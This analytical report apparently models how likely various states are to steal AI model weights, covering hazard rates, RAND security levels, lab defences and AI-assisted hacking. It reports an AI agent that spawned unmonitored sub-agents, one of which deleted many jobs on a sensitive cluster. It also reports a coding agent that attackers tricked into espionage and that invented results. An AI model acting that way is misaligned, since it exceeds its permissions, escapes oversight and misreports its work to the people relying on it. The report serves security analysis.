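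The experiments are almost thirty years old, and an intelligence service that keeps finding new zero-days may take much longer to run out of methods than the attackers in them did. But there is reason to doubt a constant rate even for the best attackers, because a figure of 30% often reflects uncertainty about the lab's security as well as luck.

Suppose the lab is equally likely to be weak or strong, and the reference state would succeed in 60% of years against a weak lab but never against a strong one. Its chance in the first year is 30%, as before. Its chance over three years is half of 1 − 0.4³, or 47%, rather than the 66% implied by a constant 30% a year. The second state's chance can't exceed 50% even over a century, because there is an even chance that the lab is too strong for it. Each year without a theft is evidence that the lab is strong, so an outsider should lower their estimate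 of the hazard rate even if neither the lab nor the state changes. This example is extreme, but the same effect applies less strongly to any lab whose defences are uncertain.

A constant rate can also be too low. A state that spends its first two years gaining access may be much more dangerous in the third. To allow for changes in either direction, the analyst can choose a different hazard rate for each year and add them:

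chance of theft = 1 − e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + h₃))

If the reference state's rates are 0.36, 0.25 and 0.15, they add up to 0.76, and its chance of stealing the model within three years is 53%. For a state with four times those rates, the chance is 95%.

### Choosing the reference state

An error in the reference state's chance affects every other estimate. If the true figure is 15% rather than 30%, the chance for a state with half the hazard rate falls from 16% to 8%. The ranking of the states stays the same, so the error matters more to a lab estimating its total risk than to one deciding which state to worry about most.

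The reference state should be the one whose chance of stealing the model the analyst can estimate most directly. For a leading American lab, that is probably China, which has a long public record of cyber-espionage and strong motives. The United States would be a poor choice, even though it ranks first on most measures of capability, because so few of its operations are public.

The reference state's chance of stealing the model also shouldn't be too close to 100%. If the strongest state has a 99% chance against a weak lab, a state a quarter as capable has a chance of 25%, 68% or 96%, depending on whether the analyst multiplies the probability, the hazard rate or the odds by a quarter. Using the strongest state as the reference prevents probabilities above 100%, because every multiplier is then 1 or less, but it doesn't make the three answers agree.

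Analysts can compare states with a hypothetical baseline instead of a real country. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) measures how much AI helps attackers by comparing those who use it with a baseline of attackers who use little or no AI. A similar baseline for theft could be "a state that mounts two OC4 operations a year against this lab". It would stay the same when a real country reorganises its intelligence services, and officials might find it less awkward to discuss. However, someone would still have to decide how each real state compares with it. Analysts who use a real country as the baseline also need to specify a date, because "four times as capable as China" would mean something different in 2026 from what it meant in 2018.

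Changing the reference state is easy with odds or hazard rates. Suppose State A has a multiplier of 1, State B has 4 and State C has 2. To make State B the reference, an analyst divides each multiplier by 4, which gives 0.25, 1 and 0.5 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. This doesn't work with capped probabilities. Four times 30% is 120%, which is capped at 100%, and a quarter of 100% is 25% rather than the original 30%.

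Analysts can use the same property to check an expert's judgements. If an expert says State B is four times as capable as State A, and State C is half as capable as State B, then State C should be twice as capable as State A. The analyst can ask the expert to compare State C with State A directly. If the expert answers "about the same", one of the three multipliers needs to be reconsidered.

### Capability in general risk methods

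Companies had to quantify the threat from attackers long before the theft of model weights became a concern. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) calls Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) one of the most established quantitative methods. The Open Group, an industry consortium, defines FAIR's terms in its *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* standard.

FAIR calculates how often a company suffers a loss by multiplying how often attackers act against it (the attempt rate) by the chance that an attack succeeds (the success chance). Capability affects only the success chance, while willingness to attack affects the attempt rate. For an event that can happen only once, The Open Group recommends stating the probability that it happens within a given period, which suits the theft of a particular model.

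FAIR ranks attackers by percentile instead of using a capability multiplier. An attacker at the 90th percentile is more capable than 90% of the relevant group. FAIR also rates defences by the percentile of attackers they can resist. The chance of success is the probability that the attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defences. If a state's teams were spread evenly between the 70th and 100th percentiles, a third of them could beat defences rated at the 90th.

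Measuring capability as a percentile can't produce answers above 100%, but it is awkward for comparing states, because doubling the 60th percentile is meaningless. And if the group is all the world's hackers, the teams that China, Russia and Israel would use against an AI lab are probably all in the top 1%, where percentiles are least useful for telling them apart. An analyst could rank them only against other state teams, which FAIR allows because users define the group of attackers, but would then have to decide how the teams of perhaps thirty secretive states rank against each other.

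The Open Group also warns against assuming that the most capable member of a group is always the one attacking. The same reasoning supports treating each state as a mix of operations of differing capability.

A recent variant of FAIR does lead to a multiplier. Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, replace the percentiles with a capability score T and a resistance score R, and calculate the chance of success as

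V = 1 / (1 + e^(R − T))

Rearranging the formula gives odds of success of e^(T − R), so each extra point of capability (T) multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. Raising T by ln 4, or about 1.4 points, multiplies the odds by four. This supports using odds for differences in skill, although the formula is the paper's own choice and not part of the FAIR standard.

Their numbers are less convincing than their formula. For the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts, they take an exploitability score of 2.87 from a standard scale for software flaws, divide it by the maximum of 3.887 and treat the result, 74%, as the attacker's chance of success. The scale was not designed to measure probabilities, so this is the same mistake as using a country's score in a ranking as a multiplier. They then multiply by about 1.1 attempts a year and get 0.84 successful attacks a year. Because this is a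 rate, the chance of at least one successful attack within a year would be 1 − e^(−0.84), or 57%.

A different approach is to build a separate model for each kind of attacker. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) divide cyber risk into scenarios that each combine an attacker, a target and a method of attack. For each scenario they estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that the steps of the attack succeed and the resulting harm. Two of their scenarios are ransomware attacks by OC3 attackers and disruption of infrastructure by OC4 attackers.

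This takes much more work than using a multiplier, but the analyst doesn't have to assume that one number describes a state's advantage at every step. When nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help attackers in one scenario, they disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't go above 100%, which leaves less room to disagree. Like those quantities, a capability multiplier has no upper limit, so it may help to ask experts for each state's probability directly and calculate the multiplier afterwards. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

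### A separate multiplier for each route

The simplest way to allow for a state's uneven skills is to give it a separate multiplier for each route of attack. Three routes cover most of what matters for model theft: remote intrusion, insiders, and supply-chain access (reaching the lab through a company that provides its software, equipment or services).

Routes can differ enormously in how often they are attempted and how likely each attempt is to succeed, so a route with a far lower chance of success can still be the more dangerous one. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Risk Terminology* gives the example of a company that loses ten laptops a year, each with a 1% chance of exposing confidential information, and has a malicious insider once in ten years, with a 25% chance. On average, the laptops cause one exposure every ten years and the insiders one every 40, so the laptops cause exposures four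 times as often. (The institute's table gives the laptop figure as once a year, which must be a slip.)

Hazard rates are the best quantity for combining routes, because the rates of independent routes add up, like those of independent states. If hᵣ is the reference state's hazard rate for a route and mᵣ is the second state's multiplier for that route, then

chance of theft = 1 − e^(−(m₁h₁ + m₂h₂ + m₃h₃))

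In the following example, the second state is a mediocre hacker but very good at recruiting employees. All the figures are invented.

| Route | Reference state's hazard rate | Second state's multiplier | Second state's hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intrusion | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Insiders | 0.10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Supply-chain access | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.35 | | 0.41 |
| Chance of theft within a year | 30% | | 34% |

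The second state is slightly more likely to steal the model, although it is much weaker on two of the three routes. Multiplying the three multipliers would make sense only if every theft needed all three routes. It would give a combined multiplier of 0.3 and only a 10% chance of theft.

Some thefts need more than one route. For example, an employee might provide a password that hackers then use from abroad. The analyst should count such an operation under only one route.

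Adding the rates also assumes that the state pursues all three routes at full strength, but a small intelligence service might have to choose. *MATRA* (2026), a method for assessing attacks on AI agents, compares the attacker's capability with the skill each route requires. It then takes the route with the highest likelihood, because it expects attackers to choose the easiest one. In the example, the second state's best route is through insiders, with a 26% chance, and the reference state's is remote intrusion, with 18%. The gap between the two states is wider than when the rates are added, because the reference state no longer benefits from being reasonably good at all three routes. *MATRA* also has a measure that covers all feasible routes, for cases where several are about equally easy.

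Even if the state pursues every route, the outcomes may not be independent. One overstretched security team might miss both the hacker and the insider. Thefts by different routes would then tend to happen in the same years, and the chance of at least one would be lower than 34%. That chance can't fall below 26%, the chance for the best single route, or rise above 36%, the sum of the chances for all three. In this example, the assumption of independence affects the result much less than the multipliers do.

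The range would be wider if several routes were about equally promising. Under NRC guidance for nuclear plants, analysts treat separate human errors as independent unless they can justify a link between them. That default seems less safe for an AI lab, where a determined attacker looks for the weakness that all the defences share. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* mentions work that extends FAIR with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others. These networks can represent such links, but the analyst still has to supply a number for each link.

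Separate multipliers also show why a state's overall multiplier at one lab doesn't apply at another. In the example, the second state's total hazard rate is 1.17 times the reference state's. Suppose another lab screens and monitors its employees so well that the reference state's hazard rate for insiders is only 0.02. The reference state's total is then 0.27 and the second state's is 0.17, so the overall multiplier drops to 0.63, although neither state's espionage capability has changed.

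## How do a lab's defences change what the difference is worth?

In the last example, better screening of employees lowered a state's overall multiplier because it closed the route that state was best at. Defences can change a multiplier just as much when two states use the same route and one is more skilled. Extra skill adds little if almost anyone could break into the lab, but it may determine which states have any real chance if hardly anyone could.

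### One gap, three targets

The capability-score model gives each attacker a score a and each target a difficulty d on the same scale. The chance that one operation succeeds is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

This is the formula from Hossain and Calboreanu's variant of FAIR, written with different letters. Examiners also use it, with students in place of attackers and questions in place of targets. An attacker whose score equals the target's difficulty succeeds half the time. The chance of success depends only on the difference between the score and the difficulty, so the analyst can put zero anywhere on the scale.

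Here two states with a fixed gap of two points attack three targets:

| Target | Difficulty | Stronger state (score 3) | Weaker state (score 1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 95% | 73% | 1.3 |
| Middling | 2 | 73% | 27% | 2.7 |
| Strong | 6 | 4.7% | 0.7% | 7.1 |

The stronger state is 1.3 times as likely to succeed against the weak target and seven times as likely against the strong one, although neither state's capability has changed. For still harder targets, the ratio approaches e², or about 7.4. The ratio of the hazard rates also rises, from 2.3 to 7.2, but the odds ratio is 7.4 in every row.

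Most known state operations hit ordinary companies. An analyst who saw the two states succeed against such companies 95% and 73% of the time might conclude that the stronger state is 1.3 times as capable. Dividing its 4.7% chance against the strong target by 1.3 would then give the weaker state a 3.6% chance, more than five times the model's figure.

To apply the model to a real lab, an analyst can set the reference state's score to 0. If that state's chance of success is P, the lab's difficulty is ln((1 − P)/P). If P is 30%, the difficulty is 0.85, and a state scoring two points lower would have a 5.5% chance of success.

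The model may exaggerate the difference between states at well-defended labs, because it leaves out luck. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the strong target has left a weakness that any attacker would find, such as an exposed password. The two states' chances of success then rise to 5.7% and 1.7%, and the ratio between them falls from 7 to 3.4. A lab that wants to keep out weaker states should therefore worry about its own mistakes, even if it has designed excellent defences.

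The model can also understate the gap, because a single score can't represent the lack of one essential capability. If the only way in requires someone to enter a building, a state with no agents in that country has no chance, however good its hackers are.

### Steps and alternative routes

The number of steps in an attack has a similar effect. Suppose a theft takes five steps, all of which must succeed. If the stronger state has a 90% chance at each step, its chance of completing the theft is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the weaker state has a 70% chance at each, its chance is 0.7⁵, or 17%. The stronger state is then about 3.5 times as likely to complete the theft, although it is less than 1.3 times as likely to succeed at any one step.

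Now suppose there are five routes and the thief needs only one to work. The stronger state has a 50% chance of success on each route and the weaker state has 25%. The stronger state's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, and the weaker state's is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. The stronger state is twice as likely to succeed on each route but only 1.3 times as likely to steal the model.

Both calculations assume that the outcomes are independent.

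The odds multiplier also changes with the number of steps in the theft. In the example with steps, the stronger state's odds at each step are 3.9 times the weaker state's. For the whole theft, they are 7.1 times as high with five steps and 18 times as high with ten. The constant multiplier of 7.4 in the capability-score model holds only if the analyst can treat the whole operation as a single test of skill.

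Most real attacks combine the two structures. Suppose a theft has three steps, each step can be completed in two ways, and each way works 70% of the time for the stronger state and 40% for the weaker one. The chance of completing a step is then 91% for the stronger state and 64% for the weaker, so their chances of stealing the model are 75% and 26%. If the lab closes one of the two ways at every step, those chances fall to 34% and 6.4%. The lab is much safer from both states, but the stronger state is now 5.4 times as likely to succeed as the weaker one, up from 2.9 times.

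Defences that only slow a thief down can widen the gap between the two states' chances of success the most. Suppose that in any month the lab has a 5% chance of discovering the stronger state's intruders and a 30% chance of discovering the weaker state's. If copying the weights takes a month, the stronger state has a 95% chance of staying hidden and the weaker state 70%. If the lab limits outgoing data so tightly that copying takes a year, those chances fall to 54% and 1.4%, which makes the stronger state 39 times as likely to stay hidden. A year's delay would also leave the stronger state with an outdated model.

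### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

Estimates for real labs depend on how hard those labs are to break into. Earlier in 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a post on an AI security Substack, put the leading companies at roughly SL3. The *Financial Times* story of 4 December was slightly less favourable. In Faisal's summary, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating, while Mehta puts both companies below SL3. Brianna Rosen, who has studied both companies' security practices, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at" SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the story.

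Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a reason for caution, but the ratings could be too high or too low, since outsiders may overlook controls that would stop an intruder or weaknesses visible only from inside.

An SL3 rating gives no success chance for OC4 or OC5 operations, the ones that matter for states. The capability-score model can supply one if the analyst makes two assumptions. The first is Dean's standard, under which a lab at a given level stops an operation at the matching level 95% of the time. The second is that each step up the OC scale adds two points to the attacker's score. That figure is a guess. (The earlier example, with success chances of 5% for OC4 and 40% for OC5, implies a step of about 2.5.)

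| Lab's level | OC3 operation | OC4 operation | OC5 operation | OC5 chance divided by OC4 chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 28% | 74% | 96% | 1.3 |
| SL3 | 5% | 28% | 74% | 2.6 |
| SL4 | 0.7% | 5% | 28% | 5.6 |
| SL5 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 7.1 |

On these assumptions, an operation is much more likely to succeed against a lab just below SL3 than against a lab at SL3. If the lab is half a level below, an OC4 operation has a 51% chance of success and an OC5 operation has an 89% chance. A state that can mount only OC4 operations may therefore already have a good chance of success against today's labs, and the ability to mount an OC5 operation might multiply that chance by two or three. That is smaller than the tenfold range in the estimate of how often China tries.

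### What Anthropic's own report rules out

Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026, covering February to July. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, says the company designed its current protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic calls these protections ASL-3, which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3.

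"Out of scope" means that Anthropic doesn't claim to stop these attackers, so the report is no basis for a low estimate of the chance of theft. Such attackers might still fail, for example if they relied on known flaws and stolen passwords.

The report names ten controls. As rud.is lists them, they include:

- limits on how much data can leave the network
- approval by two people for access to the weights
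- a list of the only programs allowed to run
- hardware keys for logging in
- new identity checks every hour for powerful cloud accounts
- central monitoring for unusual activity

Several of these controls would hinder weaker states most. Hardware keys and hourly checks make stolen passwords much less useful, and the Iranians who stole from universities relied mainly on those. The two-person rule blocks a state that has recruited only one employee. A state with several unused zero-days and the patience to stay hidden has more ways around such controls. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version and didn't say which six, so outsiders can't tell which controls are least dependable.

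Two incidents in the report give some evidence of how quickly Anthropic would notice a thief. In the first, contractors misused an access key to reach Mythos Preview, and Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it. But The Next Web reports that Anthropic learned of the misuse from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks. In the second, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that no monitoring covered, and Anthropic found out because one of them had deleted a large number of jobs and the jobs were missing.

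Both incidents suggest that Anthropic reacts quickly once it knows about a problem but can be slow to discover one, although neither involved a spy and the monitoring that missed the agents exists to catch misbehaving AI. Slow detection favours patient intruders, who are likely to come from the most capable intelligence services.

Anthropic expects securing model weights to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose own security varies. Each supplier that holds a copy of the weights gives every state another way to steal them, which narrows the gap between states. The company also expects attackers to want the weights more as it closes off other ways of obtaining its models' abilities, such as distillation. That would make attempts more frequent without changing each attempt's chance of success.

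Anthropic's plans go further than its present defences. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post, says that Anthropic recommends RAND's SL4 to the industry, along with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes Anthropic's goal of starting "moonshot" research projects to reach unprecedented levels of security, though Anthropic says its goals are not "hard commitments". Anthropic announced the launch of the projects in April 2026. Starting research doesn't make a lab harder to steal from, so an estimate of the chance of theft in the coming year should give the projects little weight.

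### The AI 2027 timeline

Dean's forecast for the AI 2027 scenario, written in April 2025, gives dates for each level of weight security. Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in December 2024 and thought Google might be at level 3. The rating was low mainly because of insiders, since Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees at each company worked with the weights every day.

Dean expected the leading American companies to reach level 3 in 2026, once their models became useful enough in AI research to be worth hiding. The hardest part would be restricting the fast internet connections out of their data centres. The December reviews suggest that the companies are roughly on this schedule or slightly behind it.

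In the scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027, and the American company responds by moving to security level 4. The US government learns of the theft within a month and helps the company improve its security. Moving from level 3 to level 5 takes about a year, even when it is a top government priority. China's own project reaches level 5 a few months before the American one, partly because China has concentrated its AI work in one development zone while American data centres are spread out.

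The theft in the scenario is as much a plot assumption as a forecast, so it isn't independent evidence that a level 3 lab would lose its model. But it is consistent with the table above, in which an OC5 operation against such a lab usually succeeds.

Meeting one of Dean's levels gives less protection than it seems to, because the 95% chance of stopping an attempt applies to a single attempt lasting under two months. A state could make six such attempts in a year, one after another. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. If two states each made six attempts, the chance that at least one state succeeds would be 46%.

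To keep the risk of theft from six attempts a year to 5%, the lab would need about a 99.15% chance of stopping each one. In the capability-score model, that requires another 1.8 points of difficulty, almost a full level if each level is worth two points. An analyst who reads "SL4" as "a 5% chance of theft a year" is therefore assuming defences close to SL5.

### How many people have access

Dean also estimates that about 2,000 people at the leading American company know its most important research secrets through 2026, and that the company cuts this number to 200 and then to about 100 during 2027 because AI has taken over much of the research. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of these people work for a rival state at first, roughly the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff. The share peaks at 1% in 2026, or 20 people.

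If a state's recruits are spread at random among employees, the formula for at least one success in several attempts also gives the chance that at least one recruit has access. The table compares a state that has compromised 1% of employees, Dean's peak figure, with a hypothetical state that is a tenth as good at recruiting.

| People with access | State that has compromised 1% | State that has compromised 0.1% | Ratio |
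|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Almost 100% | 86% | 1.2 |
| 200 | 87% | 18% | 4.8 |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 6.7 |
| 200, and the state needs two of them | 60% | 1.7% | 34 |

If 2,000 people have access to the model, even a state that is poor at recruiting insiders will probably recruit one. Cutting access to 200 people removes most of the risk from that state but barely reduces the risk from a better recruiter, which still has an 87% chance of success. Requiring two people's approval has an even more lopsided effect.

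These are the chances that a lab has an insider, who would still have to get terabytes of weights out of the building. The last row is also too pessimistic, because two recruits would need the right jobs and would have to work together. Dean's figures concern secrets, which one talkative employee may be enough to leak. The number of people who can reach the weights may be smaller or larger, and a lab can reduce it without stopping anyone's research, for example by letting researchers run the model but not copy it.

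### What reaching SL5 would change

RAND called SL5 unattainable in 2024, but described what protection against the strongest states would involve. Its suggestions include networks with no outside connection, physical limits on how much data can leave a site, and special hardware that lets people use a model without giving them its weights. The SL5 Task Force, which wants to make the level achievable, is developing it into a standard for AI labs.

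Measures like these are easier to build into a new data centre than to add to an old one. They also work best if few sites hold the weights. A company that serves millions of customers from rented data centres around the world would find it hard to limit the number of sites, but it could protect unreleased models most strictly, because the public doesn't need access to them.

Better security would lower every state's chance of success, but by different amounts, and that could change which state is the greatest threat. Suppose one state has a 50% chance of mounting a single OC5 operation against a lab this year, and another mounts two OC4 operations. Using the success chances from the earlier table, their chances of stealing the model are:

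| Lab's level | State with an even chance of one OC5 operation | State with two OC4 operations |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 48% | 93% |
| SL3 | 37% | 48% |
| SL4 | 14% | 10% |
| SL5 | 2.5% | 1.4% |

The less capable but busier state is the greater threat at SL3, while the more capable state is the greater threat at SL4 and SL5. This switch doesn't happen if the less capable state is busy enough. With two points per level, an OC5 operation is at most 7.4 times as likely to succeed as an OC4 operation, so a state that mounted 20 OC4 operations for every OC5 operation by its rival would remain the greater threat at any level.

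Better defences would also change which skills matter. RAND's experts saw the largest differences between OC4 and OC5 in placing agents, getting past physical barriers and reaching isolated networks. A lab at SL5 would have closed most of the easier routes, so the states best at human espionage might become more dangerous relative to those whose main strength is hacking. Counts of zero-days would then be a worse guide to how states rank than they are now.

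Securing weights to SL5 would do little against some other threats, such as the theft of research secrets, the distillation of a released model or a demand from the lab's own government.

A state that can't break into one lab may also try another. Suppose three labs at SL3 have models that would satisfy it, and it mounts one OC4 operation against each. If each operation has a 28% chance of success, the state has a 63% chance of getting at least one model. If one lab moves up to SL4 and the state still targets each lab once, that falls to 51%. But if the state redirects the third operation to one of the two weaker labs, and the operations remain independent, its chance returns to 63%.

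## Does AI-assisted hacking narrow or widen the gap between states?

The calculations so far hold each state's skill constant. AI models can now do much of a skilled hacker's work, so a state's skill depends partly on which models it can use, and that can change within months.

### Three ways the gap could change

Suppose that without AI, a strong state's operations against a lab succeed 20% of the time and a weak state's 5% of the time. AI might help both equally. It might help the weak state more, because that state can buy skill that would otherwise take years to build. Or it might help the strong state more, because that state has better models and more chips. The table gives an example of each case, with invented multipliers on the odds of success.

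| | Strong state | Weak state | Ratio of chances | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20% | 5% | 4 | 4.75 |
| AI multiplies both states' odds by 4 | 50% | 17% | 2.9 | 4.75 |
| AI multiplies the strong state's odds by 2 and the weak state's by 8 | 33% | 30% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| AI multiplies the strong state's odds by 8 and the weak state's by 2 | 67% | 9.5% | 7 | 19 |

The weak state becomes more likely to steal the lab's model in all three cases, even when it falls further behind its rival. When AI helps both states equally, their chances of stealing the model also move closer together, because the strong state has less room to improve.

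AI that replaces staff tends to help small intelligence services more than large ones. If one service has 1,000 hackers and another has 100, and each gets AI that does the work of 500 more, the larger service's advantage falls from 10 times to 2.5 times. But if the larger service can afford ten times as many copies of the AI, its advantage stays at 10 times, and it grows if the larger service also has a better model.

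### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected the first publicly reported espionage campaign carried out mostly by AI. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe how the attackers tricked Anthropic's coding agent into helping them target about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and got into a small number of them. The AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, and people stepped in at only a few decision points. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

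If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, a team of ten could do as much hands-on hacking as 50 to 100 people did before. RAND's figures are ten people for an OC3 operation and 100 for an OC4 operation. The team would still lack an OC4 operation's human agents, legal cover and existing access. The real gain was probably also smaller, because the model exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so people had to check its work.

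The attackers' tools were simple and mostly open source, and they used a commercial American model, so a state with no good models of its own could in principle have done the same. This suggests AI helps weaker states more. But this group worked for a state that already ranks near the top on most measures, and nobody knows how well a less experienced service would do with the same model. The campaign is better evidence about the attempt rate than about the success chance, since the group attacked many targets at once but got into only a few.

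### How well the models hack

Government testers measure a model's hacking ability with both single problems and "ranges", which are simulated networks that the model has to break through step by step. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

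Progress on such ranges has been fast. A March 2026 post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, reported that over 18 months the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of the steps. A full attempt cost about £65, and no model had finished. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) found that it was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level problems, which no model could do before April 2025.

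In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They compared it with the leading American models and with GLM-5.2, until then the open-weight model best at hacking (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The tests included The Last Ones and 41 recent flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. The models had to turn each flaw into a full exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

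| | Best US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |
| Full completions in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 | 1 | – |
| Full exploits for 41 browser flaws | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The size of the gap depends on the measure, as it does with national capability. The best American models completed 1.7 times as many steps as Kimi K3 but finished the range six or seven times as often, so their odds of finishing were 14 to 21 times as high. Kimi K3 produced no full exploits, so the ratio on that measure is infinite. The samples are also small, and one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

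A state could partly make up for a worse model by trying more often. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time needs 22 attempts to have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, while a model that succeeds 70% of the time needs two. But an AI lab would probably notice some of the 22 attempts and fix the weakness they used. The Last Ones, a simulated network, has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers also built in a path for the attacker to find, and the testers gave the models their first foothold in the network.

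The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, but those safeguards would hinder a foreign state that rented the models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The practical gap between a state that rents an American model and one that runs Kimi K3 may therefore be smaller than the scores suggest.

### Who can use the best models

The first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, was a restricted American model announced in April. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights. By August, anyone with enough hardware could run a model that sometimes finished the simulation.

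AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. The paper predates the release of Kimi K3's weights. AISI warns that these figures don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

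Cost is unlikely to hold back even a poor state. AISI estimates that one long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either of two earlier Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. A state with $1 million to spend could pay for almost 12,000 runs at $85 each.

However, governments can restrict access to the strongest models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic in June 2026 to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Such rules favour the United States as long as rivals cannot use the models, but resellers and stolen accounts make the rules less effective.

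Restricted models could matter most for finding zero-days. RAND's experts gave OC3 attackers a score of 2 out of 5 for having zero-days at scale, and OC5 attackers a 5. Anthropic has since reported that a preview of its most advanced model independently found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. A small team with such a model might close much of that gap, but the gap would widen if only a top intelligence service had one.

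The leading models have also kept improving. On 1 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest range. The range contained no planted flaw, so solving it is better evidence about real networks than solving The Last Ones. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability".

AI-assisted hacking seems to widen the gap between some states and narrow it between others. It probably widens the gap between the United States and most other states for as long as American companies or the government hold back the best models. It may narrow China's lead over Russia, North Korea and Iran, because those three can download many of China's best models. China would still have an advantage in chips, and perhaps in unreleased models.

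### What attackers do with AI

Real attacks have grown more in number than in sophistication. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC said AI had made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The NCSC thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

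The FBI says that criminals and state-sponsored groups both use one of the most common hacking tools. Many attackers combine such tools with cheap open models or with access to models from illegal resellers, so they don't need a leading model of their own. This is consistent with AI helping weaker attackers more than stronger ones, at least against organisations with poor security.

These attacks are less of a threat to a well-defended lab, because they are easy to detect and a thief has to stay hidden while copying terabytes of weights. The NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

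Cheaper attacks could still lead more states to try to steal a model. An operation that costs $10 million and succeeds 5% of the time makes sense only if the model is worth more than $200 million to the state. If AI cut the cost to $2 million, that threshold would fall to $40 million at the same success rate. Noisy tools discourage attempts because they raise the chance of getting caught. In its 2026 annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but not to change their goals. If so, attempts will increase mainly because they cost less, and the increase will be largest among states that had found them too expensive.

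### Estimates by attacker skill

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the organisation SaferAI, estimates how much AI helps attackers at each of RAND's levels. Murray and colleagues model nine kinds of attack, from an amateur's invoice fraud (OC1) to a leading state's theft of weapons designs (OC5). For each, they calculate expected yearly harm from estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. They do this under three conditions: with little or no AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a hypothetical AI that can solve every problem in two hacking benchmarks. Nine human experts supplied estimates for one kind of attack, and a language model playing the part of several experts supplied them for the other eight.

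In one scenario, OC3 gangs hold small companies' data to ransom. Murray and colleagues assume that, without AI, ten gangs would each make 200 attempts a year. The simulated experts' most likely values are 12 gangs and 215 attempts each with the AI of October 2025, and 18 gangs and 250 attempts each with the hypothetical AI. The chance of success rises from 1.6% with the October 2025 AI to 4.4% with the hypothetical AI. However, the range for the 1.6% figure is 0.4% to 15%, so even the direction of the change is uncertain.

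The AI of October 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for the OC1 amateurs, but Murray and colleagues otherwise found no clear relationship between attackers' skill and how much AI helped them. AI increased the number of attacks most for OC1 and OC2 attackers in two of the scenarios.

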